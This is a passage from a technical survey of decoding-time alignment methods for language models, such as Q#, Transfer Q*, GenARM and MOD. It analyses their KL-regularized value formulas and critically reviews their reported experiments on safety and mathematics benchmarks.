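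If "good" counts as safe in the restaurant model, a threshold of 0.6 blocks "Quite", which disturbs 45% of the safe responses, within the limit of 77%. A threshold of 0.4 disturbs none of them and still blocks every "bad" ending. However, it leaves "Quite" at probability 0.6, whereas FUDGE's exact conditioning lowers it to 0.455. Both methods always give a "good" verdict, but the KL divergence is 0.46 nats for the filter and 0.42 for exact conditioning. The filter therefore does not solve the RLHF objective, even with perfect values.

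The proof does not hold when the values are learned, so Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold using held-out safe responses, which restores control over the rate of unnecessary interventions. They tested Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, using as the scorer a small network that takes the model's internal state as input. At similar levels of safety, filtered responses stayed closer to the unguided ones than responses from ARGS, controlled decoding or CARDS did, even though all of these methods used the same scorer. The filtered responses were also about as helpful, and sometimes more so.

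They also argue that a threshold is more robust to errors, because an error matters only if it moves a token's score across the threshold. To test this, they added random noise to the scores, up to twice the scores' standard deviation. The table gives the percentage of harmless responses.

| Dataset | Unguided | Filter, no noise | Filter, most noise | Controlled decoding, no noise | Controlled decoding, most noise |
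|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84.0 | 93.5 | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76.0 | 93.5 | 87.5 | 79.5 | 79.5 |
| BeaverTails | 86.0 | 92.5 | 89.5 | 88.5 | 87.0 |

The filter was safer in 14 of the 15 combinations of dataset and noise level, but it was already safer without noise. On two of the three datasets, the largest noise reduced the filter's safety more than controlled decoding's, although standard errors of about two points make these changes uncertain. The comparison also applied controlled decoding very weakly, with β = 5. At that setting, a token certain to lead to a safe response gets only 1.22 times the weight of one certain to lead to an unsafe response, so neither the scores nor the noise can change the output much.

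## Learning the exact value: Q#

The tilted optimum depends on how the reward varies among the possible completions of a prefix, not only on its average. Zhou and colleagues therefore designed Q# (read "Q-sharp") to learn the whole distribution of final rewards when the reference model completes a prefix. The decoder then computes the soft value from this distribution.

### One network for every β

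Suppose a network predicts, for a prefix s and a candidate token a, the probability z_i that the reference model's completion will earn reward r_i. The exact weight for the token is then

W(sa) = Σ_i z_i exp(r_i/β)

and the soft value is β log W(sa). The probabilities z_i describe the frozen reference model, so they do not depend on β. A developer can train the network once and choose β when generating text. A network trained to output the soft value itself would be correct for only one β.

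When the reward can take many values, Q# divides its range into bins and trains the network to predict the probability that the reward will fall into each bin. On the right branch of the two-branch tree, the correct probabilities are 0.95 for a reward of 0 and 0.05 for a reward of 1. These two numbers are enough to compute the soft value at any β. Bin width limits how small β can usefully be. With bins 0.1 wide, the centre of a bin can differ from the true reward by up to 0.05. This error changes a weight by a factor of up to 1.05 at β = 1 and up to 148 at β = 0.01.

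In mathematics, where an answer is either right (1) or wrong (0), the network needs to predict only the probability p that the reference model will finish correctly. The weight becomes

W(sa) = 1 + p(exp(1/β) − 1)

Controlled decoding estimates the same p but uses exp(p/β) as the weight. If one token raises p from 0.8 to 0.9, Q# multiplies its weight by about 1.125 for any small β. Controlled decoding multiplies it by exp(0.1/β), which is about 2.7 at β = 0.1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.01.

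Zhou and colleagues used β = 0.1 in most of their experiments. The weight is then 1 + 22,025p, which is proportional to p to within 1% when p exceeds 0.5%. For this reward and this β, the rule is therefore almost the same as FUDGE's with a correct answer as the desired attribute, and the methods differ mainly in how they collect training data. Zhou and colleagues point out that FUDGE's derivation uses Bayes' rule and does not solve the KL-regularized problem, which is true in general.

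### The training loop

Q# trains its network in rounds:

1. Begin a response with the current guided policy.
2. At a randomly chosen step, switch to the frozen reference model and let it finish the response.
3. Record the final reward as the label for every prefix from the switch onward.
4. Add these examples to the data from earlier rounds and refit the network, which defines a new guided policy.

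The reference model has to write the ending because the soft value is an average over the reference model's completions. A guided ending would succeed more often and make p too high. Prefixes before the switch get no label because the guided policy wrote some of the tokens that followed them.

The guided policy writes the opening so that the training data include the prefixes the decoder will later encounter. Zhou and colleagues took this approach from DAgger, a 2011 method for imitation learning. Suppose a certain prefix appears once in 1,000 responses from the reference model, but in half of guided responses. Training on 1,000 reference responses would give the network about one example of the prefix, too few to estimate its value reliably, while 1,000 guided openings could give it 500. Controlled decoding trains only on responses the reference model might write, so its scorer can be accurate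 on those responses but inaccurate on the text that guided decoding produces.

The prefixes in the data change from round to round, but the correct prediction for each prefix stays the same because the reference model never changes. Old examples therefore remain valid, and each round is ordinary supervised learning. In PPO, the value function has to predict the results of a policy that changes during training, and CD-Q's targets also change during training.

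For the first round, Zhou and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each training question from the reference model alone. They then discarded questions whose responses were all right or all wrong. This filter distorts the success rates somewhat. If a question's true success rate is 5%, it passes the filter about 56% of the time, and its observed success rate when it passes averages about 9%. Part of this error cancels because the decoder only compares candidate tokens for the same question. For the second round, they pooled the old and new data and retrained the network from scratch. They stopped after two rounds because accuracy no longer improved.

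### What the guarantee covers

Zhou and colleagues prove that Q# approaches the tilted optimum as the number of rounds K grows. The theorem concerns a slightly different version of the algorithm, which picks one token uniformly at random at the switch so that the data cover the whole vocabulary. Let π_k be the guided policy in round k and J its score on the KL-regularized objective. With probability at least 1 − δ,

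Σ_k [ J(π*) − J(π_k) ] ≲ A R_max ( √( L Σ_h Σ_k CV_{h,k}² ) + L max_h E_h )

The symbol ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". A is the size of the vocabulary, rewards range from 0 to R_max, and h indexes the steps of a response. L is log(1/δ) plus the regret of the learning procedure. The regret measures how much worse the procedure's predictions were, over all rounds, than those of the true distribution. If the procedure chooses among a finite number of candidate functions, its regret is at most about the logarithm of that number.

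The left side is the total shortfall of all K policies. The right side grows roughly as √K, so the average shortfall shrinks roughly as 1/√K. When the reward after each prefix is nearly certain, the first term on the right almost vanishes and the average shortfall shrinks nearly as fast as 1/K.

Like the formula for the soft value, the theorem excludes tools with unpredictable output. It also assumes realizability, meaning that the network can represent the true reward distribution. For a 0-or-1 reward, it only has to represent the true success probabilities. Earlier guarantees for comparable problems usually also required that applying the Bellman equation to any function the network can represent gives another function it can represent. Q# does not need this condition because it never trains on its own predictions.

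Two quantities in the bound, CV and E_h, grow as β shrinks. CV is the standard deviation of exp(r/β) divided by its mean, averaged over the prefixes that occur in training. For a prefix with a 5% chance of success, this ratio is 0.35 at β = 1 and 4.36 at β = 0.1. E_h is the largest value of exp([R_max − V(sa)]/β) at step h, over everything the reference model might generate. If some prefix can lead only to a reward of 0 and R_max is 1, E_h is exp(1/β), or about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 485 million at β = 0.05.

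For 0-or-1 rewards, the paper bounds CV by √((1 − p)/p) and E_h by the largest 1/p, neither of which contains β. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the guarantee can be independent of β if the reference model is likely enough to solve the problem. But this condition must hold for every prefix and candidate token, including the last token of a wrong answer, where p is zero. There, 1/p is infinite and E_h is again exp(1/β), so the guarantee still depends on β for mathematics problems with a fixed correct answer. The bound also includes the vocabulary size, which is about 128,000 for Llama 3. The bound shows that Q# converges to the right policy given enough data, which is not true of controlled decoding, but it does not realistically estimate how much data that takes.

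### Accuracy and drift on mathematics problems

In the main experiments, a scorer built from the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 guided two Meta models from 2024, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The tests were GSM8K and 500 high-school competition problems from MATH. Each cell shows the percentage of problems answered correctly with a single response, with the KL divergence from the reference model in parentheses.

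| Reference model and test | Unguided | Controlled decoding | Q# |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 69.1 | 77.8 (6.39) | 78.4 (2.65) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 82.9 | 84.5 (7.43) | 85.1 (3.67) |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 25.4 | 24.9 (15.27) | 27.1 (7.14) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 43.9 | 45.3 (26.8) | 46.7 (8.69) |

Q# was more accurate than controlled decoding in all four cases, but only by 0.6 to 2.2 points. With 500 problems, the standard error of an accuracy near 45% is about 2.2 points, although comparing the methods on the same problems removes some of this noise. The difference in KL divergence from the reference model is much clearer, with controlled decoding's two to three times as large.

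A comparison at a single setting could favour whichever method has the better-chosen β, so Zhou and colleagues also varied β on held-out GSM8K problems. Q# was more accurate than controlled decoding at equal KL divergence. As β fell, the KL divergence of controlled decoding rose steeply, and its accuracy eventually dropped below that of the unguided model. This is mostly due to the weight formulas, since controlled decoding turns a small error in p into a very large preference when β is small, while the weights in Q# never differ by more than the ratio of the predicted probabilities.

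One of the paper's examples shows a mistake that guidance can prevent. The problem is to find how many dozen cookies Shannon needs if she eats two a night for 30 days. The unguided model correctly calculates that she needs 60 cookies, but then answers seven dozen because 84 is more than 60. With Q#, the model divides 60 by 12 and answers five. However, the reward depends only on the final answer, and some guided solutions reach the right answer through a confused step.

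The same figures show that Q#'s learned scores are too inaccurate to produce the tilted optimum in the theorem. At β = 0.1, exact guidance would answer correctly more than 99% of the time on any problem that the reference model solves 1% of the time. It also can't score below the reference model on the KL-regularized objective. If the reported divergences are in nats per response, Q# on GSM8K with Llama 3 8B scores 0.784 − 0.1 × 2.65 = 0.519, while the unguided model scores 0.691. Q# would have the higher score only for β below about 0.035. Controlled decoding would score 0.139 at β = 0.1, so Q# is the better approximation of the two.

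The sampling settings may account for some of the gap. Zhou and colleagues generated all responses at temperature 0.8 with top-p 0.9, so even perfect scores would not have produced exact samples from the optimal policy. If the KL measurement compares the policy under these settings with the unaltered reference model, part of the reported divergence comes from the settings rather than the guidance.

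### Larger models and ablations

A small scorer can guide a much larger model. With Llama 3.1 70B as the reference model, the 1B scorer raised accuracy on MATH from 60.6% to 63.1%, and a 3B scorer raised it to 64.1%, both at a KL divergence of about 5 nats. The gains were smaller for the older Llama 3 70B, whose accuracy rose from 45.6% to 46.4% with the 1B scorer and to 46.7% with the 3B scorer.

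Zhou and colleagues also took the most common of eight answers from the guided 8B version of Llama 3.1, which gave 60.1% accuracy, close to that of one unguided response from the 70B version. They suggest the smaller system as a low-resource alternative. It needs far less memory, but generating eight responses with its nine billion parameters takes about as much computation as generating one with the 70B version.

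The ablations changed one part of Q# at a time. They used held-out problems from the training sets, where accuracy was higher than on the test sets.

| Version | Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B, MATH |
|---|---|---|
| One labelled prefix per response | 80.5 | 64.5 |
| Network scores the whole vocabulary at once | 81.4 | 66.4 |
| Squared error instead of cross-entropy | 81.4 | 65.4 |
| Standard version, one round | 82.3 | 67.4 |
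| Standard version, two rounds | 83.5 | 68.5 |

Labelling every prefix after the switch made the largest difference, although many of the resulting examples share a reward and so are not independent. The second round added about one point on each dataset. This is modest evidence that training on guided openings helps, because that round also added more data. The differences are small, but in each comparison the same choice did better on both datasets.

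The true probability p minimises both cross-entropy and squared error, but cross-entropy penalises an error of a given size more heavily when p is low. Predicting 0.01 when p is 0.05 adds as much squared error as predicting 0.46 when p is 0.5, but about 13 times as much cross-entropy. This gives cross-entropy an advantage for Q#, which needs accuracy at low p because its weights depend on the ratios of the predicted probabilities.

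The standard network reads the prefix followed by one candidate token and outputs a single number. Scoring the whole vocabulary this way would be too slow, so Zhou and colleagues scored only the 20 most probable tokens and found similar performance. They also adjusted the network's attention so that all 20 candidates could share one pass without influencing one another. Q# therefore adds one pass through the small network per generated token, rather than one per candidate as in ARGS.

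### Later methods and what they change

Q# needs a reward for every finished response. *PITA* (Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) keeps Q#'s training loop but replaces the reward with comparisons. At a random point in a guided response, the reference model generates several completions by sampling and one by greedy decoding. A judge then decides whether each sampled completion beats the greedy one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that a sampled completion wins equal its reward minus the greedy completion's reward. The greedy completion's reward is the same for every candidate token at that prefix, so it cancels.

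The exact soft value requires the average of these odds raised to the power 1/β. PITA's network predicts the average probability of winning, and the decoder uses it as if every completion had the same chance. Suppose that β = 1, that half the completions after one token win 90% of the time and the other half 10%, and that every completion after another token wins 60% of the time. The exact rule gives the first token about three times the weight of the second, because its average odds are 4.56 against 1.5. The approximation gives the first token two thirds of the weight of the second, because an average probability of 0.5 corresponds to odds of 1. PITA therefore discards the same kind of information as controlled decoding.

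On GSM8K with Llama 3 8B, PITA reached 77.11% accuracy at a KL divergence of 6.15, while Q# with true correctness labels reached 78.4% at a divergence of 2.65. Bobbili and colleagues attribute PITA's larger divergence to using a language model as the judge. When they instead trained a reward model on the comparisons and ran Q# with it, accuracy fell to 67.23%, below the unguided model's 69.1%, so the exact formula for the soft value did little to offset a poor reward.

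*Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) also trains in rounds, but after the first round the guided policy writes the whole response, and its final reward becomes the scorer's training target. The target then changes whenever the policy does, and it omits the KL penalty for drifting from the unguided model. On the right branch of the two-branch tree at β = 1, a guided policy succeeds 12.5% of the time, so the scorer would learn 0.125 and prefer that branch to the certain 0.1 on the left. The soft value on the right is only 0.082, because it subtracts the KL penalty for the guided choice. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* notes that a sampler's final reward estimates its ordinary value and cannot in general replace the regularized value. Evolutionary Guided Decoding can still be useful for raising reward. With GPT-4 as the judge, its responses had a 77.52% win rate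 over the unguided model's in multi-turn dialogue.

Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, average W over prefixes to get one number per vocabulary token. They add the logarithm of that number to the token's raw score at every step, whatever the prefix. The method needs no scorer during generation and works through commercial interfaces that let users adjust token scores. To estimate the average, they sample responses from the reference model and add exp(r/β) divided by the token's probability whenever that token appears at a sampled position. Dividing by the probability corrects for common tokens appearing more often.

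A fixed adjustment is exact only if log W(sa) is the sum of a term that depends only on the token and a term that depends only on the prefix. This is plausible for formatting and for ending a response, but not for choosing the next step of a calculation. With Llama 3.1 8B, the method raised accuracy on MATH from 30.30% to 33.14%, and the adjustments mainly favoured tokens typical of well-formatted solutions. Some of the gain may come from correcting the format, because Zhou and colleagues measured an unguided accuracy of 43.9% on a subset of the same problems with a different prompt. A policy trained by reinforcement learning remained stronger. In a separate test that rewarded short answers, the fixed adjustment reduced the average length from 941 to 864 tokens, while training reduced it to 466.

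Other work keeps a Q#-like scorer but changes how the decoder uses it. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) trains a classifier on 2.5 million reasoning traces to predict, from any token, whether the response will be correct, incorrect or too long for the length limit. It uses the scores to choose among blocks of text. *KARL* (2026) applies this search to a model already trained by reinforcement learning, using a four-billion-parameter scorer. It runs several searches in parallel and combines their answers. Like blockwise controlled decoding, this search does not sample from the tilted optimum.

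*Twist functions* are an older name for learned approximations to W. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses them in the same next-token rule, multiplying the reference probability by the twist function's output. It points out the drawback that each token then requires a pass through two networks, as in Q#.

The soft value can also be used to train the policy's weights. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) estimates it only at the prompt, as β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over sampled responses. It then fits the policy so that β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] equals the reward minus this estimate, as it does for the tilted optimum. The estimate is biased because it takes the logarithm of a sample average. Like any sampling estimate of Z(x), it is also far too low when β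 is small and the sample misses the rare correct answers.

*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) uses the same kind of estimate, with a recent copy of the policy as the reference. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) studies a training method that replaces the soft value at the prompt with the average reward. Controlled decoding makes the same substitution at every prefix.

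*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) goes further and uses the policy itself to represent the soft value at every token. At the optimum,

V(sa) = V(s) + β log[ π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ]

so a policy network together with a small additional output for V(s) gives the value of every candidate token. Fitting these values automatically changes the policy, and no separate scorer is needed when generating text. The same equation means that anyone with access to an optimal policy and its reference model can read off the differences in soft value between candidate tokens without training a value function.

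## Taking the value from another aligned model: Transfer Q* and GenARM

Developers can often download an aligned model that someone else has already trained on human preferences. Transfer Q* (Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) uses such a model to predict the reward that each candidate token will lead to. It doesn't train a value function, but it runs the aligned model many times for every token. GenARM avoids these repeated runs by training a reward model that is itself a language model and so scores every possible next token.

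### Direct transfer

In direct transfer, the aligned model π_A is assumed to be the tilted optimum for the target reward r at some β. The decoder chooses each token in four steps:

1. Sample k candidate tokens from π_A (ten in the experiments).
2. Let π_A finish the response after each candidate.
3. Score each finished response with r.
4. Draw a candidate with probability proportional to π_A(a|s) exp(score/α).

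Here α sets the strength of guidance at each token, while β belongs to the earlier training of π_A. The score of one completion estimates E_A[r | sa], the expected reward when the aligned model finishes the prefix, so the intended rule is

π(a|s) ∝ π_A(a|s) exp(E_A[r | sa]/α)

Transfer Q* is controlled decoding with the aligned model in place of the reference model. The reward model scores only finished responses, which avoids the main problem with ARGS. But the decoder has to generate about 81,000 tokens of completions to produce a 128-token response.

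Chakraborty and colleagues present E_A[r | sa] as an estimate of the unregularized optimal value. They argue that controlled decoding estimates this value poorly because it uses completions from the reference model. The aligned model does give a closer estimate. However, the tilted optimum requires the soft value V, and the aligned model's expected reward is higher than that:

E_A[r | s] = V(s) + β KL( π_A(·|s) ‖ π_ref(·|s) )

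This follows because V is defined as the best attainable reward minus the penalty. In the restaurant example at β = 0.5, the soft values after "Quite" and "Very" are 0.717 and 0.955. The aligned model's expected rewards are 0.881 and 0.985, and the unregularized optimal value is 1 after either word.

If π_A really is the tilted optimum, the decoder needs none of these scores, because sampling from π_A is already exact.

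### Tilting past the optimum

The problem that Chakraborty and colleagues set out to solve starts from the reference model, but their algorithm starts from π_A. The aligned model already contains the factor exp(r/β), so the decoder applies the reward a second time. If the second tilt were exact, the probability of a response would be proportional to

π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x,y) × (1/β + 1/α) )

This is the tilted optimum for a smaller penalty weight, αβ/(α + β), which is half the original weight when α = β.

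The next table applies this to the restaurant example with α = β = 0.5, using exact expected values. The third row, in which the unregularized optimal value guides the reference model, is the solution to the stated problem. The last column is the KL-regularized objective at β = 0.5.

| Policy | Probability of "Very" | Expected reward | KL from reference | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.400 | 0.660 | 0 | 0.660 |
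| Tilted optimum (π_A) | 0.518 | 0.935 | 0.218 | 0.826 |
| Reference guided by unregularized optimal value | 0.400 | 0.923 | 0.221 | 0.812 |
| Direct transfer | 0.569 | 0.991 | 0.372 | 0.805 |

Direct transfer earns more reward than the aligned model π_A but must score lower on the objective, because π_A is the unique maximiser. The result is close to the tilted optimum for β = 0.25, which has an expected reward of 0.991 at 0.369 nats, so most of the error in this example comes from tilting twice. Tilting twice may suit a developer if the available model was trained too cautiously, but it solves a problem with a weaker KL penalty than the original one.

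The practical algorithm differs slightly from the formula because it exponentiates the reward of a single completion rather than the average reward over the aligned model's completions. An exact second tilt would use the average of exp(r/α) over those completions as the weight. One completion gives a very noisy estimate of either weight.

### Bounds on lost reward and drift

For direct transfer, Chakraborty and colleagues bound the gap between the highest possible expected reward and the reward their decoder obtains. Let ρ* be a policy that attains the highest expected reward when drift costs nothing. By the chain rule, their bound is in essence

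E_ρ*[r] − E_π[r] ≤ β KL(ρ* ‖ π_ref) − α KL(π ‖ π_A)

The first term arises because π_A maximises the KL-regularized objective, so its reward can fall short of ρ*'s by at most the penalty on ρ*. The second term reflects the extra reward from guidance. If the values are exact, each guided choice gains at least α times its divergence from π_A, so guidance never lowers the expected reward below the aligned model's.

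In the restaurant example, the bound is 0.19 and the actual loss is 0.009. The bound is much weaker when the best response is rare. If the reference model gives the single best response a probability of one in a million, the first term is 1.38 at β = 0.1. With rewards between 0 and 1, the loss can't exceed 1 anyway, so the bound is uninformative unless the second term is large. The bound also limits only lost reward, so a decoder can satisfy it and still score badly on the KL-regularized objective.

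A separate bound limits the drift. For rewards between 0 and r_max and responses of T tokens,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ (1/β + T/α) r_max

The aligned model can raise the log-probability of a response by at most r_max/β, and guidance can add at most r_max/α at every token. For T = 128, α = 1, β = 0.1 and r_max = 1, the total increase is at most 138 nats. An exact second tilt would limit it to (1/β + 1/α) r_max, or 11 nats, at any length, because intermediate soft values cancel, unlike the expected values used in guidance. The 138-nat bound is probably loose, since most tokens change the expected reward only a little, but it does not rule out drift that grows with length.

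### Indirect transfer

An aligned model may have been trained for a different reward, r_A. Indirect transfer reweights its completions to estimate what a model aligned to r would have written. If π_r is the tilted optimum for r, dividing its closed form by that of π_A cancels the reference model:

π_r(y|x) / π_A(y|x) = exp( [r(x,y) − r_A(x,y)]/β ) × Z_A(x)/Z_r(x)

An average over samples from π_r equals an average over samples from π_A in which each sample has this ratio as its weight. For completions of a particular prefix sa, the weight is

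w(y) = exp( [r(x,y) − r_A(x,y)]/β ) / E_A[ exp( [r − r_A]/β ) | sa ]

and the score for the token is E_A[w r | sa]. The developer does not need to know r_A, because the log-ratio between π_A and the reference model recovers it up to a constant that cancels.

The denominator is harder to obtain because, like the exact next-token weight W, it averages an exponential over every possible completion and differs between candidate tokens. The algorithm draws only one completion per candidate, and if the decoder estimated the denominator from it, the weight would always be 1 and indirect transfer would become direct transfer. Using more completions helps only if the two rewards are similar. At β = 0.1, a one-point difference in r − r_A changes the weight by a factor of about 22,000, so a single completion can dominate the average.

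The paper's equations and its algorithm also differ in two places. One equation uses the weight for the whole response, which includes an unwanted factor for the part already written, while the algorithm correctly uses the weight for the completion alone. Guidance also tilts π_r in the equations but π_A in the algorithm. The algorithm's output therefore remains tilted toward the aligned model's old reward, r_A, and approaches the optimum for that reward as guidance weakens.

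### Transfer Q* against other guided methods

Chakraborty and colleagues tested direct transfer in six set-ups, using DPO-trained models as the aligned models. In three of these set-ups, GPT-4 compared responses to 300 prompts. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that Transfer Q* won or tied. Nectar is a dataset of questions and multi-turn conversations.

| Compared with | UltraFeedback, Zephyr-7B | HH-RLHF, Pythia-6.9B | Nectar, Starling-7B |
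|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS on the reference model | 86.67 | 72.00 | 75.34 |
| ARGS on the aligned model | 68.00 | 71.33 | 74.00 |
| Controlled decoding, approximate version | 66.67 | 65.34 | 67.34 |

ARGS on the aligned model is the fairer comparison, since both methods then benefit from DPO training. Transfer Q* still did better, as we would expect, since it scores finished text. The comparison with controlled decoding is much less informative because Chakraborty and colleagues had no access to that method's code and used an approximate version without a trained adapter. The trained prefix scorer is the central part of controlled decoding, so these results do not show how Transfer Q* compares with the method Mudgal and colleagues proposed.

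The paper also reports that Transfer Q* achieves up to 1.45 times the average reward of controlled decoding. Its charts set the reference model's reward to 0 and Transfer Q*'s to 1, so if the ratio uses this scale, controlled decoding achieved at least 69% of Transfer Q*'s gain over the reference model. The sample responses vary in quality. One prompt asks for the next number after 2, 6, 14, 30 and 62, and the Transfer Q* response states that each term is three times the previous one, although 14 is not three times 6.

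The indirect transfer experiments either changed the target reward artificially, by making the reward model's last layer sparse, or used a different reward model. Indirect transfer had the highest average reward in each case, and it beat direct transfer in the artificial tests. As in the main ARGS test, the same reward model guided and scored the text.

### A reward model that is a language model

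Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2025), in *GenARM*, start from an ordinary preference dataset and train a language model π_r whose log-probabilities serve as rewards. The reward of a response is a sum of token scores:

log π_r(y|x) = Σ_t log π_r(y_t|s_t)

For a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r, the training loss is

−log σ( β_r log π_r(y_c|x) − β_r log π_r(y_r|x) )

where β_r is a scale chosen before training. This is the DPO loss without the reference model's probabilities. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the learned reward is β_r log π_r(y|x), so the decoder for a penalty weight β is

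π(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s) × π_r(a|s)^(β_r/β)

Each token needs one pass through the frozen model and one through the reward model. Training a version of this reward model with seven billion parameters took 12,162 seconds, compared with 11,722 for an ordinary reward model of about the same size.

Xu and colleagues prove that this form of reward loses no generality for whole responses. For any reward r, they define a distribution proportional to exp(r). Its log-probability differs from r only by a constant for each prompt, so using either as the reward gives the same tilted optimum. This requires the sum of exp(r) over all responses to be finite. The sum is finite if response length has a limit, but infinite for a bounded reward if responses can be arbitrarily long.

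The GenARM paper concludes from this result that its method can guide a frozen model to any distribution that an ordinary reward model could produce. This holds if we multiply the probabilities of whole responses and normalize once. But the decoder normalizes at every token, which generally makes the resulting distribution inexact, as with expected-value guidance.

Perfect training does not remove this error. Xu and colleagues also prove that only one distribution π_r represents each reward, so the comparisons, with unlimited data, determine every token score. At that limit,

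β_r log π_r(a|s) = U(sa) − U(s), where U(s) = β_r log Σ_y exp(r(x,y)/β_r)

and the sum runs over all completions of s. U is a soft value that counts every completion equally, while the exact rule weights each completion by its probability under the reference model. In the restaurant example, "Quite" and "Very" each have one good and one bad completion, so π_r gives both words the same score. GenARM then leaves "Very" at 0.400 instead of raising it to 0.518. At β = 0.5, its policy is the same as the one in the third row of the earlier table, with an objective of 0.812.

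Equal counting also means that the ideal π_r would almost never stop early, because stopping leaves one completion while continuing leaves an enormous number. A real network is far from this ideal because it starts as a fine-tuned language model and trains on few comparisons. Its scores therefore depend on its starting point as well as on the reward.

This also makes the experiments harder to interpret. In the main test, π_r started as a copy of the frozen model and the decoder used an exponent of 1. Even without preference training, that decoder would square the model's next-token probabilities, which sharpens the distribution exactly as sampling at a temperature of 0.5 does. Some of GenARM's advantage could come from this sharpening.

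### GenARM's results

The main test used the LLaMA-7B model and HH-RLHF prompts from the ARGS experiments, with responses of up to 128 tokens. Xu and colleagues set β_r to 0.05. With an exponent of 1, this corresponds to β = 0.05. GPT-4 judged 300 pairs of responses for each comparison. The last column shows how long the other method took to generate 128 tokens; GenARM took 7.28 seconds.

| Compared with | GenARM wins | Ties | GenARM loses | Time |
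|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 65.33% | 8.22% | 26.44% | 7.74 s |
| Transfer Q* | 66.22% | 5.89% | 27.89% | 130.53 s |
| CARDS | 54.67% | 5.22% | 40.11% | 87.09 s |

GenARM clearly beat ARGS and Transfer Q*, beat CARDS by a smaller margin, and was about level with a DPO-trained model. Transfer Q* was at a disadvantage because the implementation stopped each completion after 20 tokens to save time, so its reward model had to score unfinished text. Xu and colleagues also describe its completions as coming from the base model. If that was true in this test, Transfer Q* lacked the aligned model it depends on.

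Training π_r involves no reference model, so a developer can pair π_r with any model that uses the same vocabulary. Xu and colleagues used this flexibility for weak-to-strong guidance, in which a small reward model steers a larger language model. They trained a 7B reward model on UltraFeedback and used it to guide the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Tulu 2, an open model family from 2023. On the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instructions, GenARM outperformed both the unguided model and ARGS at every size. At 70B, it recovered more than 70% of the gain from training the large model with DPO.

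ARGS again did poorly because it scores unfinished text. At its usual weight of 1.5 it produced gibberish, so Xu and colleagues lowered the weight to 0.4. GenARM succeeded at all three sizes, which shows that inexact token scores can still be useful across one model family.

Several reward models can also guide one language model. For rewards with weights w_i, the decoder multiplies the reference probability by each π_r,i(a|s) raised to a power proportional to w_i. Xu and colleagues trained separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness and varied the weights during generation. On the instruction-tuned model Alpaca-7B, GenARM combined the two qualities better than rewarded soups, a method that averages the weights of separately trained models. The same 7B reward models also steered a 65B model. Adding the weighted log-probabilities gives the exact combined reward for a whole response,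 but the decoder still normalizes at each token.

### Mixtures of aligned models

A developer who already has several aligned models can combine them without any reward model. Suppose each π_i is the tilted optimum for its own reward r_i, with the same reference model and the same β. If the weights w_i sum to one, multiplying the closed forms gives

Π_i π_i(y|x)^(w_i) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp( Σ_i w_i r_i(x,y)/β )

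The right-hand side is the tilted optimum for the weighted reward. In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) derive this result and a more general version for other divergences. Their decoder, MOD, applies the product one token at a time and chooses the most probable token. They acknowledge that applying the product to tokens instead of whole responses may reduce performance.

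Real aligned models are only approximately optimal. Shi and colleagues show that the product of such models loses at most 2 exp(C) L on the regularized objective. L is the largest error in any response's log-probability, and C is an upper bound on the KL divergence from the reference model to each π_i and to its exact optimum. At C = 2, the bound is about 15L, and L may be large for long responses. The bound applies to the product over whole responses and excludes the error from greedy token-by-token decoding.

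In one experiment, Shi and colleagues combined a 7B coding model with two 13B Tulu 2 models, one trained for safety and the other for general quality. With weights of 0.75, 0.10 and 0.15 respectively, the mixture scored 45.12 on a coding test and 44 on GSM8K, while the coding model alone scored 41.68 and 33. With nearly equal weights, the mixture's coding score fell to 21.95, lower than any of the three models scored alone. Weights can also be negative. On a separate safety task, giving the safety model a weight of −4 made responses much more harmful, although nobody had trained a harmful model.

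Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *Collab*, switch between aligned models instead of multiplying them. At each step, every model π_j proposes ten tokens, and the decoder gives each token the score

E_{π_j}[r | sa] − α KL( π_j(·|s) ‖ π_ref(·|s) )

It then takes the token with the highest score from any model. The KL term is the same for all of one model's tokens, so it acts as a penalty for using that model at that step. The expected reward is computed as if π_j generates the rest of the response, although the decoder may switch to another model at the next token. The score is therefore too low for prefixes from which switching between models could yield a higher reward, much as expected-value guidance does not account for later guidance.

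The paper's bound on lost reward includes the largest difference, over all responses, between the target reward and the hidden reward of one of the models. This term is large if the two rewards differ greatly on even one response.

In seven set-ups, GPT-4 rated *Collab*'s responses at least as good as those of its individual models, each decoded with Transfer Q*, in 55% to 72% of comparisons. When prompted for 10 + 10 + 10 − 30, both individual models output −10, while *Collab* output 0. Switching between two similar models gave poor results, and the average reward rose as more models with different strengths were added.

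## Sampling methods that correct an inexact value

A guided decoder with inexact values samples from the wrong distribution, and drawing more responses from it doesn't fix this. But every finished response has an exact reward, which a sampler can use to correct errors in the values that guided decoding. Several such samplers approach the tilted optimum as they use more computation.

### Rejection sampling and its cost

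Rejection sampling, described earlier, needs no value function at all. It keeps each response from the reference model with probability exp((r − r_max)/β). The average acceptance probability over the reference model's responses is Z(x) exp(−r_max/β), so the expected number of draws for each response kept is

exp(r_max/β) / Z(x)

If some response attains r_max, this is also the largest value of π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over all responses.

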